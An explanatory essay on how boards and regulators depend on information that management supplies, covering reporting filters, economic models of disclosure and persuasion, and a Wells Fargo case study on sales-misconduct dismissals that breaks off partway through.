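# How boards and regulators oversee firms through information that management supplies

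## Where does an overseer's information come from?

Corporate overseers watch over a firm and have authority over it, but they do not run it. Boards of directors and regulators do most of this work. Shareholders elect the members of the board, which sits at the top of the company and can dismiss its chief executive. A regulator is a public agency with legal powers over some part of the firm's conduct, such as the safety of its products or the soundness of its finances.

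The executives whom boards and regulators oversee also write most of what those overseers read. Management-supplied information means the reports, figures and briefings that executives and their staff prepare for the board or the regulator, and it forms much of the evidence on which overseers judge the executives. Usually this works tolerably well. After serious failures at the bank Wells Fargo and at Boeing over its 737 MAX airliner, much of the argument was about what information had reached the people at the top. Companies that build AI now report on themselves in the same way, and AI systems have begun to draft some firms' reports.

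### What a board does

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, and in practice boards direct rather than manage. The state's summary of the law lists long-term plans, strategy, and hiring and firing executives among the board's decisions. Executives, or "management", do the rest. Fairfax (2012) argues in *Managing Expectations*, a law-review article on directors' duties, that as companies grew larger and more complex, monitoring overtook managing as the board's main job. Directors occasionally vote on a merger, but otherwise they monitor the officers who run the business.

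The board of a listed American company has about ten members, according to *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, a survey for the National Association of Corporate Directors (Sikora, 2025). Full boards commonly meet between four and twelve times a year. Committees do the detailed work, and The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, finds that most boards have three or four of them. The audit committee, typically four people, oversees the accounts and the auditors. A compensation committee sets executives' pay, and a nominating committee looks for new directors.

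Most directors are independent, meaning they are not executives of the firm and have no material tie to it. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires an independent majority, as FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards* reported in 2003. Under those rules, the law firm Perkins Coie explains, nobody who has worked for the company in the past three years counts as independent. A director with no job at the firm can judge its chief executive more freely. But the rule also excludes the people who know the firm best, so an independent director starts out relying on executives for facts.

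Two kinds of auditor somewhat reduce the board's reliance on management. Internal auditors are employees who test the firm's controls and report to both the audit committee and management. The external auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines the financial statements and gives an opinion on them, but does not audit the whole business. The audit committee must meet management, the internal auditors and the external auditors separately, because separate sessions may bring up more than joint ones, according to the NYSE's commentary. The exchange's current text also requires the committee to set up a way for employees to send it concerns anonymously (NYSE, 2026). This is an independent channel, a source that reaches the overseer without management's editing. Most of what a director reads, however, comes in the "board pack", the papers that the company sends out before each meeting.

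### How a figure reaches the board

A hypothetical company makes electric room heaters in six factories. In March one factory tests 2,000 heaters, and 41 overheat. A technician logs all 41. The supervisor has them retested and records the 12 that pass as test errors. The plant manager's monthly report gives 29 failures.

At head office, the operations staff combine the results from the six factories and get 48 failures in 12,000 tests, or 0.4 per cent, which is within the company's tolerance of 0.5 per cent. The factory with 29 of those failures is no longer listed separately. The risk staff keep a register of serious incidents, but it includes only those that injured someone or cost more than a million dollars, and no heater has done either. A lawyer reads the draft board paper and deletes "fire hazard" because nobody has established that there is one and the phrase could hurt the company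 in a lawsuit. "Overheating" becomes "thermal exceptions". The chief executive's office adds a sentence about new test equipment.

In late May a director reads: "Thermal exceptions were 0.4% of units tested, within tolerance. New test equipment is now in place at all six factories." Both sentences are true. Nobody on the way up had to intend to hide anything, either. The supervisor may really have had a faulty test rig, and the lawyer was doing a lawyer's job. (The caution about wording is real enough: Mondaq's *Corporate Governance Field Guide*, written by lawyers, advises companies to draft board minutes with litigation in mind and directors to avoid keeping notes of their own.)

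Before any of this, somebody had to decide to test heaters for overheating. Stevelman and Haan, in *Boards in Information Governance*, argue that boards should take part in such decisions, because what a firm measures shapes what everyone in it pays attention to. A board that leaves these decisions to management sees results only for what management chose to measure.

The corporate secretary handles the last stage, arranging the agenda and compiling the board pack. In *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight*, Morrison (2026) summarises surveys by the Society for Corporate Governance and describes secretaries as "information curators" who help management determine what directors need to know. One secretary told the researchers, "Nothing gets on the agenda unless I, as the corporate secretary, put it there." The law firm Outside GC notes in *Best Practices For Board Meeting Preparation* (2023)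 that the general counsel or the finance chief often holds the post. In those companies, one of the executives the board oversees also controls the pack.

Some secretaries do not act as gatekeepers. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides 2026), a guide from the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland and a company that sells board-reporting services, quotes one whose team does not review papers at all. Checking falls to the executive who sponsors the paper, and sponsors generally have no time for it. Only 56 per cent of the organisations in the guide's data give management a clear brief on what the board wants. Without one, the people writing papers have to guess what to include, which probably explains a fair amount of what directors never see.

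### How much a director can read

Surveys put a public-company director's work at roughly 240 to 320 hours a year, or six to eight working weeks, spread over every meeting and committee. Spencer Stuart (2024), a recruitment firm, found an average of 242 hours, while an undated edition of its survey has 321, including travel. Sikora reports more than 300 hours, up from under 250 a decade earlier.

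The packs have also grown. *Information overload* (2019), by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, reports from interviews with directors and company secretaries at financial firms that packs often ran past a thousand pages, with about a week to read them. Across a wider range of organisations, Pantelides puts the average at 220 pages in 2025, up 27 per cent since 2019. That figure comes from a firm that sells help with board papers and so has an interest in finding them too long, but American directors make the same complaint, which half of the organisations in the Society's research had heard. Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) reports totals of 300 to more than 500 pages across a round of board and committee meetings.

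Pantelides estimates, only from anecdote, that directors spend about four hours reading a board pack, or 65 seconds a page for a pack of 220 pages. Sixty-three per cent of the guide's respondents were not confident that the board had fully read its pack. Whoever writes the summary at the front therefore decides much of what the board takes in.

### What a regulator receives

The heater company also answers to a product-safety regulator, whose officials may visit a factory once every several years. Before a new heater goes on sale, the company files a declaration that the design meets the safety standard and attaches a computer simulation and some laboratory results.

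An engineer simulating a heater has to assume how far it stands from the nearest curtain. At one metre the casing peaks at 71 degrees, below the legal limit of 80, but at thirty centimetres it would reach 84. The engineer chooses one metre, as the instruction leaflet recommends, and records the assumption in an appendix. For the laboratory tests, a manager takes ten heaters from the newest factory, and all ten pass. Compliance staff assemble the file, a lawyer checks its wording against the rule, and an executive signs it. The official who opens the file sees a peak temperature of 71 degrees and ten passes. She could ask about the distance to the curtain if she reads the appendix and thinks to question the assumption.

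Once the heaters are on sale, the company has to decide which complaints to pass on. Reporting rules of this kind depend on the firm's judgement. British financial regulators, for instance, require senior managers to disclose anything of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice", according to ICAEW, so managers have to judge whether the regulator would want to hear about something it doesn't yet know about. Some regulators rely on the firm even more through delegated certification, in which they authorise the firm's own employees to check compliance on their behalf.

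A regulator usually has powers that a director lacks, including the power to compel a firm to produce documents, fine it, or stop a product. To use these powers well, the regulator needs a reason to look, and the file on the heater contains none.

### Five filters

A filter is a step at which information drops out or changes on its way up. Five kinds recur.

- Selection is the choice of what to leave out. A hospital reports its waiting times for surgery to the board and omits those for the emergency department.
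- Aggregation merges a problem into a larger category. A railway counts its signal failures under "delays, all causes".
- A threshold sets what counts as a case. A water company reports sewage spills that last more than 24 hours, and a spill of 23 hours goes unreported.
- Framing pairs a problem with reassurance. "We had two data breaches this quarter, and more staff than ever have completed security training."
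- Timing is the choice of when to tell the overseer. A drug maker's board hears about a failed trial a week after it approved the factory for the drug.

Some filters distort information more than others. At the heater company, counting 12 failures as test errors lowered the bad factory's rate from about 2 per cent to just under 1.5 per cent. Averaging that factory with the other five lowered the reported rate to 0.4 per cent. Of the two steps, averaging is the one an honest analyst would take without thinking.

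None of the five is improper in itself. A board that heard about every failed heater would have little time for anything else, so somebody has to set a threshold. Companies also often frame information openly, as a service to directors. One participant in the research Morrison summarises said authors must supply a short executive summary "so the topic is framed right and the board is warmed up".

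### False reports and curated reports

A false report contains at least one statement that does not match the facts. A statement in the heater paper that no heater overheated in March would have been false, and the technician's log would have proved it. In a curated report, the author has chosen what to include, how to group it and how to present it, but the statements may all be true. The heater paper is curated, and an auditor who checked each sentence against the company's records would find no errors. To find the trouble, she would have to ask for information that is not in the paper, such as the failure rate at each factory.

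A report can be false without any intent to deceive, as when a tired analyst types a wrong number, and an executive can deliberately mislead the board using only true sentences. Every report shorter than the firm's complete records is curated, including the good ones, so the term is not an accusation. Pantelides urges authors to select strictly while staying candid about bad news. But a director may be unable to tell a candid paper from a slanted one just by reading it.

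### Why overseers accept this

It would be expensive for boards and regulators to gather information without relying on management. Ten directors who each work 300 hours a year put in 3,000 hours, about as much as one and a half full-time employees, and they may oversee tens of thousands of people. To check the facts themselves, they would need their own accountants, engineers and lawyers, and shareholders would pay for each department twice. Testing every product itself would make a regulator similarly expensive for taxpayers.

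Money would not buy all the expertise anyway. The engineer who built the heater simulation knows its weak points better than any outsider will. Fairfax doubts that part-time outsiders can have the knowledge or the capacity to monitor a large, complex company effectively, however seriously they take the job. Longer hours would help, but Sikora points out that a director who spends too much time at the firm invites questions about whether he is still independent of it.

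Overseers also rely on management when time is short. If a supplier goes bankrupt on Monday and the board has to approve a new contract by Friday, only people inside the firm can write the briefing paper in time.

Overseers mostly trust the people who report to them, usually with good reason. Most managers usually have nothing to hide, and an executive caught lying to the board can expect to lose the job. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), part of an online casebook, explains that Delaware law protects directors who rely reasonably and in good faith on officers' reports, since nobody can expect them to verify every detail. In a 1963 case that Fairfax recounts, the state's supreme court held that directors may rely on their subordinates' honesty until something puts them on notice of wrongdoing. The later Caremark duty also requires directors to try in good faith to have a reporting system.

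ICAEW calls giving boards raw data "unhelpful and dangerous" because directors lose sight of the big picture. It found, however, that some directors feel more comfortable with raw data, and that some executives like to send it because it shows they are hiding nothing. Pantelides quotes a finance chief who calls papers that include everything their author knows "saturation bombing". If the heater company's board asked for everything, it would have a week to find the technician's log for March in a thousand pages.

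## Why can a report mislead an overseer who knows it may be slanted?

Directors know that executives write the board pack, and most would expect them to present things favourably. A sceptical director still has to decide how much to discount a report. That depends on what management would have sent her if things had gone badly, which she usually can't see. Economists have studied versions of this problem since around 1980, mostly through simple models of salesmen and prosecutors rather than boards. In some of these models the sceptic learns the whole truth, but in others she draws every correct inference and still approves many bad projects.

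### What a clean report is worth

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 have a serious problem. Each board receives a report that either is clean or raises an alarm. Of the 900 companies without a problem, 855 (95 per cent) send a clean report and 45 raise a false alarm.

The value of a clean report depends on the 100 companies in trouble. If reporting is good, only 20 of them send a clean one. There are then 875 clean reports in all, and a director holding one should put the risk of a problem at 20/875, or about 2.3 per cent. If the filters on the way up are heavy, 90 of the 100 send a clean report, and the risk is 90/945, or about 9.5 per cent. She started at 10 per cent, so she has learned next to nothing. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

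P(problem | clean report) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

For the heavily filtered report, 0.90 replaces 0.20.

A heavily filtered report can match a good one word for word. A director who mistakes the first for the second underestimates the risk by a factor of four. A sceptical director who gives even odds to each kind of reporting estimates the risk at about 6 per cent. That estimate is sensible, but it is the same for every company that sends her a clean report. Scepticism can correct her confidence, but she still cannot tell which of those companies is in trouble, because the filters removed that information.

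Heavy filtering also makes alarms less reliable. With good reporting, 80 troubled companies and 45 healthy ones raise an alarm, so an alarm has a 64 per cent chance of indicating a real problem. With heavy filtering, only 10 troubled companies raise one, along with the same 45 healthy ones, and the chance drops to 18 per cent. After investigating a few of these alarms, a board might reasonably stop following them up.

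Reading more reports of the same kind helps less than it seems to. If four quarterly reports were independent, four clean ones would lower an overseer's estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent under heavy filtering. But an averaging step that hides one bad factory in March will hide it again in June, so the later reports add even less.

### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981 two economists argued that a sceptical reader could do much better than this. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller cannot lie on the label, but he can leave it blank or write something vague. A customer who reads "at least six apples" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven and charged more.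 By the same logic, a blank label means an empty box. The seller knows that customers reason this way, so he prints the true number.

If customers assumed that an unlabelled box held the average of 50 apples, every seller with more than 50 would print the number. The remaining unlabelled boxes would then average 25, so sellers with between 25 and 50 would label theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only empty boxes were unlabelled.

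Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. If the buyer can detect any withholding, he assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom suggests that the same kind of model could describe a regulated firm and its regulator. By the same reasoning, a division head would include safety in his board paper, because the directors would otherwise assume that his safety record was terrible.

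If boardrooms worked like this, laws against lying would make laws that compel disclosure unnecessary. Grossman wrote partly to examine whether disclosure laws are needed, but his model assumes that sellers know their own quality, customers can check any claim for free, and explaining the product costs nothing. He points out that a doctor could hardly explain his contribution to the study of ulcers without giving the patient four years of medical school. An engineer who briefs a regulator on a simulation has much the same difficulty. For products that buyers can't assess, Grossman shows that a full warranty against breakdown can substitute for disclosure. Executives seldom offer a board anything so complete, though pay that the company can take back after a failure rests on a similar idea.

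Milgrom openly assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." Of his assumptions, this one fits boards worst, because an auditor could hardly confirm that statement for a director.

He also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the data, which is closer to the case of a director with a few hours to read a few hundred pages. There is then an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by abandoning alone) in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items that fit within the buyer's limit.

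Suppose a company has 20 performance scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and management picks the best five for its summary. Those five will average about 86. A director who takes them as typical will think the company excellent, when the expected average of all 20 is 50. A more careful director realises that she has the best five. The lowest of them will be around 76, so she infers that the other fifteen are below that and average about 38, which brings her overall estimate back to 50. Her estimates are therefore right on average across many companies. But if two companies have the same top five scores, she will receive the same summary from both, even if one has its other fifteen scores in the seventies and the other has them all below ten.

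### When the manager may not know

Silence is also much weaker evidence of bad news when the manager may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He assumed that the manager might have no information and that outsiders could not check.

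In a simple version, a project's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the manager knows it with probability q. He wants the board to value the project as highly as possible. If he knows the value, he can either prove it or say that he doesn't have a figure yet. He will disclose any value above a threshold t and say he has no figure if the value is lower. At the threshold he is indifferent, so t must equal the value the board places on the project when he reports no figure.

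A silent manager may be uninformed, which has probability 1 − q, and then his project is worth 1/2 on average. Or he may know that the value is below t, which has probability qt, and then it is worth t/2 on average. The board's estimate is the weighted average of the two:

t = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

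t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that the manager knows the value | Threshold below which he keeps quiet | Share of silences that hide bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 55% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 78% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

When the manager is informed half the time, he can stay silent about a project worth 0.05 and have the board value it at 0.41. The board's valuations are still correct overall, because it also values the projects of uninformed managers at 0.41 when they are worth 0.5 on average, and this offsets its overvaluation of the hidden projects. Unravelling returns only as q approaches 1, and it returns slowly. Even a manager who is informed 99 per cent of the time can hide the worst 9 per cent of projects.

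A credulous board does worse. If directors assume that a manager who reports nothing has an average project, worth 0.5, he hides every project worth less than that, however well informed he is.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) finds that, in a wide class of persuasion games, doubt about what the sender knows is enough to rule out full truth-telling as an equilibrium. It also gives conditions under which a reader choosing between informants should care more about expertise than about shared interests.

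A rule that makes a firm run a test and keep the result raises q, the probability that management has the information, so the overseer can infer more from silence. An executive who avoids commissioning the study keeps q low, so his silence reveals less, and he can truthfully tell the board that he has no figure. Directors also need to know which figures to ask for. At Wells Fargo, one such figure was the number of employees the bank had dismissed over its sales practices.

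### Choosing the test

In Dye's model, a manager sees a result and then decides whether to hide it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) instead describes a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of his investigation to a judge, but can choose what to investigate, which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The paper shows that this choice alone can double his conviction rate, even when the judge is perfectly rational.

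The same numbers apply to a board that has to decide on 100 projects, 30 of them sound. The directors consider it equally bad to approve an unsound project and to reject a sound one, so they approve a project whenever they think it is at least 50 per cent likely to be sound. Without a report they would reject all 100, and with a perfect test they would approve only the 30 sound ones.

Management designs a test that all 30 sound projects pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsound ones. Half of the 60 projects that pass are sound, so the board has 50 per cent confidence in each and approves them all. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a decision-maker who is indifferent between two options does what the persuader wants, but passing 29 unsound projects instead of 30 would break the tie and lose management only one approval.) The directors know that management designed the test to win approvals, but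 they approve anyway because, on the information they have, approving is no worse than rejecting.

Bayes' rule allows this because it fixes only the average of the board's beliefs. Sixty per cent of the time the board is 50 per cent confident that the project is good, and 40 per cent of the time it is certain that the project is bad, which averages out at the 30 per cent confidence it started with. Management designs the report so that a pass is only just convincing enough for the board to approve the project. All the bad news falls in the rejections, which the board would have made without a report.

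The board gains nothing from the report. If it had rejected all 100 projects, it would have been right about 70. With the report, it rightly approves 30 and rightly rejects 40, so it is still right about 70.

The board could make better decisions by setting a higher standard for approval. If management believed that the directors would insist on 75 per cent confidence, it would have to tighten the test until only 10 unsound projects passed. The board would then approve 40 projects and decide correctly on 90. But it would find this standard hard to keep, because a project with a 60 per cent chance of being sound is still worth approving when it comes up, and executives will know that.

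A board that already approves by default seems to be in a worse position. If 60 of the 100 projects were sound, the directors would approve them all without a report, so management would do best to supply a report that changed nobody's mind. Routine oversight is often similar. A board that sees a 10 per cent chance of a serious problem will normally let the business carry on, and executives who want this have little to gain from a report that might prevent it.

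Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that management commits to a test before knowing the result, and that the board knows which test it chose. They give several real cases that come close, such as drug trials, whose designs companies must submit to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. A quarterly dashboard with fixed definitions is also a fair approximation. The simulation at the heater company fits less well, because the engineer could see what each distance to the curtain would produce before choosing one metre. A board paper that executives draft after seeing the results fits even less well.

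Weaker commitment does not help the persuader, however. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he can never gain more in other communication games than in theirs, so he can get at most 60 approvals if the directors understand the test. If they believed that the test was perfect when in fact every project passed it, they would approve all 100. An official who never reads the appendix that mentions the curtain is closer to the position of these misled directors than to the judge's.

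Both sides in the prosecutor example also agree from the start that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. Alonso and Câmara drop that assumption in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. Dropping it seems right for boards, because chief executives tend to think better of their projects than outsiders do. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) deals with an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the proportion, facing a judge who does. In companies, the overseer is more often the one who lacks this kind of information.

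### When a tougher board may hear less

Directors advise executives as well as monitor them, and an executive may want the advice without the monitoring. Adams and Ferreira modelled this tension in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007). In their model, the chief executive knows which set of projects the company should consider. If he tells the board, the directors can study those projects and give him better advice. But they also become more likely to overrule him, which he wants to avoid because his favourite project is not quite the best one for shareholders and he values being in charge for its own sake.

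Adams and Ferreira assume that independent directors are more willing to overrule a chief executive. Independence, I, runs from 0 to 1, and he shares what he knows only if I is no higher than

I′ = (V − v) / (v × (b − v)).

Here V is the variance of his estimate of the best project without the board's advice, v is the variance with it, and b is the value he puts on keeping control. (The formula applies when b is larger than v. Otherwise he always shares.)

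Suppose, for illustration, that the best project lies somewhere between 0 and 1 and the chief executive's preferred project is 1/12 away from it. Adams and Ferreira's equations then give V = 1/12 and v = 1/36. If b is 4, the limit on board independence is about 0.50. Sharing information with a fully independent board would raise his chance of being overruled from 0.7 per cent to 3.5 per cent. That is a net loss to him of about 0.11, and he would gain only 0.056 from the better advice, so he keeps quiet. With a board half as independent, the loss falls to 0.055 and he shares. If b were only 2, he would share with any board.

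These sizes shouldn't be taken too seriously, though the direction of the effect is more plausible. A chief executive with a b of 4 values control about 70 times as much as the advice, and his small chance of losing control follows from a convenient assumption about how much effort monitoring takes.

A board may not be able to get information from a chief executive by ordering him to share it and punishing him if he doesn't. Adams and Ferreira argue that part-time directors may not know what information to ask for. And if there is a good chance that the chief executive has nothing to report, punishing silence will often punish the innocent, because the board can't tell whether he is withholding information or has none, which is the problem Dye described.

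They conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board, because a tough board can't monitor well without information. But if the chief executive cares little about control, even a fully independent board gets the information and uses it. Companies can also separate advising from monitoring, as German companies do with a management board and a supervisory board. In their model, the chief executive always confides in the management board because it only advises him, so shareholders can make the supervisory board as independent as they like. They see an American audit committee as somewhat similar and think it should be fully independent.

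Tests of the theory have been indirect. Adams and Ferreira themselves say it would be hard to test how much managers share with their boards, since researchers usually can't see what a chief executive left out. Some researchers have instead surveyed directors, and found that those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they took less part in boardroom discussion than those whom the chief executive often asked for advice. Others have studied takeovers, using social ties between directors and the chief executive as a measure of friendliness. Where the buyer's board had such ties, investors reacted better to a bid if the buyer had a great need for advice, and worse if it had a great need for monitoring.

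Both findings fit the theory, but also other explanations. A chief executive who likes to consult people may recruit directors he knows. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach emphasise in their survey of research on boards that who sits on a board and what the board does are determined together, and that many studies can't separate the two. Takeover returns are also only an indirect measure of what the board was told. A rule that forces companies to appoint more independent directors provides a better experiment, if researchers can measure what those directors are then told.

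According to the governance magazine Board Agenda, however, Gregor and Michaeli find in theoretical work that chief executives prepare a more informative report when the board is less friendly. Their empire-building chief executive gives the board just enough detail to discourage it from finding out more for itself, and a suspicious board presumably needs more detail.

The disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about what directors can learn without the chief executive's help. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a board that doesn't know which projects matter can't learn anything useful about them, so it has no threat to make. In Gregor and Michaeli's model, the board can investigate, and the report has to be good enough to dissuade it. If that is the right reading, toughness and independent sources of information work best together, and a company that adds independent directors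 without giving them such sources is taking a greater risk.

Consulting more sources doesn't always help either. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is burdensome, each informant may disclose less because others are disclosing too, and the reader can end up worse off with more informants. When concealment is burdensome instead, each informant's candour can, under some conditions, encourage the others to be candid. The value of hearing from more of a firm's staff therefore depends partly on whether they are burdened by speaking up or by keeping quiet.

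### Long relationships and honest mistakes

Grossman assumed that the seller had no long-term relationship with the buyer, to make the case for concealment as strong as possible. A chief executive ought to be more candid than that seller, because he faces the same directors for years, and if they catch him leaving something out, they may distrust everything else he sends.

It works only if the omissions come to light, though, and the reports themselves give little sign of them. In the example of the 1,000 companies, good reporting raises an alarm 12.5 per cent of the time and heavily filtered reporting 5.5 per cent of the time. If each report covers a fresh period with its own 10 per cent risk, the chance of ten clean reports in a row is 26 per cent under good reporting and 57 per cent under heavy filtering. Because such a record is about twice as likely under heavy filtering, it should make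 a director somewhat more suspicious of the reporting, although most people would probably find it reassuring.

Repetition can also give managers a reason to delay disclosure. *Not Only What But also When* models a manager who can choose when to disclose and finds that investors interpret later disclosures more favourably. Managers who care about the short-term share price, for example because they are about to issue new shares, are more likely to disclose early.

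Penalties for lying bring real companies closer to the models of Grossman and Milgrom, in which nobody lies, but they also encourage managers to leave out bad news. A penalty for omissions would be harder to enforce, because the board would have to show that the manager knew the information he left out.

Some managers have also convinced themselves that the good news is true. A manager who believes the overheating came from a faulty test rig isn't hiding anything, and penalties don't deter him because he thinks he has nothing to disclose. In Dye's terms he is uninformed, and the more managers like him there are, the easier it is for one who is knowingly hiding bad news to pass as one of them.

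The clean-report calculation still applies to him, because it depends on how often a company in trouble sends up a clean report, whatever the reason. To estimate how often that happens, a director would need a list of past problems that came to light other than through management's reports, such as through a customer or an inspector, and the board packs from the months before each one.

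## Why did Wells Fargo's board not learn how many employees had been dismissed?

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, ran its branches through a retail division called the Community Bank, which gave branch staff daily targets for selling accounts and cards. Some employees met the targets by opening accounts without customers' permission. Some also moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look used, a practice the bank called simulated funding. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules.

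The fullest account of what directors knew is the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo. Their lawyers, Shearman & Sterling, conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. But the directors were writing partly about themselves, so other investigators' disagreements with them matter.

For years, the board's papers gave a very different picture from the bank's own records. (The bank's counts include people who resigned after an investigation.)

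| Date | What directors received | What the bank's records showed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | A list of 21 top risks, with nothing on sales conduct | 935 dismissals in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012 |
| February 2014 | Sales practices listed as a "High" risk, with no total for dismissals | 1,229 in 2013 |
| April 2015 | 93% of branches rated "Acceptable" | 1,293 in 2014 |
| May 2015 | 230 dismissals | 2,522 in 2013 and 2014 together |
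| May 2016 | 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015 | The same |
| September 2016 | About 5,300 dismissals since January 2011 | The same |

The two counts for 2014 differ slightly, and the directors do not explain why.

### Sales misconduct in the fraud statistics

Before 2014, the audit committee's quarterly papers mentioned sales misconduct in two places. One was a report, mostly about money laundering, that also covered the notices banks send the government about possible crimes. In 2009 these notices fell into 21 categories, and sales misconduct came under "False Statement". The other was the internal auditors' report, which was 50 to 150 pages long and grouped sales misconduct with embezzlement, expenses fraud and tellers who had forced their cash drawers to balance. This grouping made a sales problem look like ordinary staff dishonesty.

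Choices about what to highlight then kept sales conduct off the pages that directors were most likely to read. Most board packs from 2005 onwards had an executive overview, but before 2014 the overviews mentioned sales conduct only twice. A page of highlights, added in 2013, did not mention it at all. Senior executives also sent the whole board a quarterly list of the bank's top risks, typically 20 to 40, which did not include sales conduct until 2014.

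The independent directors are not surprised that the audit committee's papers gave the misconduct little emphasis, because it had no material effect on the bank's financial statements. They are right about the financial statements. FTI Consulting, which their lawyers hired, recalculated the bank's cross-selling figure (the average number of products per household) without the accounts that customers had never funded. The figure fell by at most 0.02 in any quarter between 2011 and 2015. But a threshold in dollars was unlikely to catch a problem that mainly damaged customers' trust.

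Investigators lower in the bank understood the problem early. In August 2004 a manager in the internal investigations group reported that cases of "gaming", or manipulating sales to meet targets, had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The manager concluded that employees felt they couldn't meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. The chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer were among the recipients. In December a task force wrote to Carrie Tolstedt, then head of regional banking, but omitted the August report's conclusions. The directors found no evidence that anyone passed those conclusions on to more senior people.

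Tolstedt ran the Community Bank from 2007 and guarded information about it closely. Wells Fargo gave its divisions wide independence, and the division's own risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported mainly to her. In 2012 Michael Bacon, the head of corporate security, drafted a passage for the audit committee about rising misconduct. Russ Anderson told him he was making the problem sound "so much worse than it is". Bacon wrote in an email that her objections were often "a classic case of minimizing" bad news, though he also called her "a fantastic business partner". That September, Tolstedt found out that a regional head, Lisa Stevens, had been discussing sales pressure with Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer. She told Stevens to stop talking to him.

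### "Only around 1%"

In October 2013 the *Los Angeles Times*, a source independent of the bank, published the first of two articles on misconduct in the bank's branches. The next month John Stumpf, the chief executive and chairman, asked how many people the bank had dismissed for it. The answer was about 1 per cent of the Community Bank's workforce a year, or roughly 1,000 people. Stumpf took this as good news, reasoning that the other 99 per cent were doing their jobs properly. Matthew Raphaelson, who set the sales goals under Tolstedt, found it "mind boggling" that the number was so low.

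The percentage was accurate, but it counted only the people the bank had caught. It also covered only one year, so the share of staff who had ever cheated had to be higher, and it could not show a trend. Allegations of sales misconduct had risen from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and had nearly tripled per employee. The dismissals also reassured the internal auditors. In December 2013 they rated the bank's controls "Effective", partly because it was finding offenders and dismissing them, so more dismissals would have made the controls look better.

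In April 2014 the Community Bank told a committee of senior executives about the 1,000 dismissals. Loughlin was surprised and concerned. Hope Hardison, the head of human resources, objected so strongly that Tolstedt phoned afterwards and accused her of "bullying" her staff. Loughlin and Hardison both reported to board committees, but the directors said the board did not hear of large-scale dismissals for another year. In February 2015 Loughlin and Hardison told the directors who set pay that the Community Bank had taken appropriate action and that nobody's pay needed adjusting.

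Stumpf, who chaired the board, also knew how many employees had been dismissed, so the number had reached beyond Tolstedt's division. The claim that the board did not know can therefore only be about its other members.

Some of the delay was accidental. Tolstedt was due to speak to the board's Risk Committee in April 2014, and Loughlin had told her that its members wanted to know whether sales pressure caused bad behaviour. A court then summoned her for jury duty, and the committee did not hear from her about this until April 2015. In December 2014, Loughlin told the committee's chair, Enrique Hernandez, that there was a "good story" on sales practices, but that he doubted the committee wanted to hear good stories. Hernandez replied that it still wanted to hear this one. Two months later, management lowered its rating of the risk from "High" to "Medium".

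### Ninety-three per cent acceptable

Tolstedt told the Risk Committee on 28 April 2015 that 93 per cent of branches had an "Acceptable" rating on the Community Bank's report card for sales quality. The card combined several measures, including whether customers had signed for their accounts and whether they had put money in them. She also reported that complaints about sales to the ethics hotline fell 10 per cent in 2014.

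Dismissals had risen 5 per cent that year. Both figures can be right, because dismissals peaked at the end of 2013 and then fell each quarter, but the 2014 total was still higher than the 2013 total. The 93 per cent, however, depended on a threshold that the division itself administered. It could not show how bad the other 7 per cent of branches were, or how many people the bank had dismissed from branches that passed.

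The committee's members thought the presentation superficial and too optimistic, and Hernandez called Loughlin afterwards to say so. They were right to discount the slanted report, but they still didn't know how many employees had been dismissed.

### The meeting of 19 May 2015

On 4 May the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank over its sales practices. Three days later Hernandez told Loughlin to arrange a presentation to the Risk Committee. He also told Stumpf that the presentation should cover both the lawsuit and sales practices more broadly.

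Stumpf read the Community Bank's first draft and asked for more information. He guessed the committee would want to know how many people the bank had dismissed over the previous twelve months, what percentage of employees that was, and how many improper accounts there had been.

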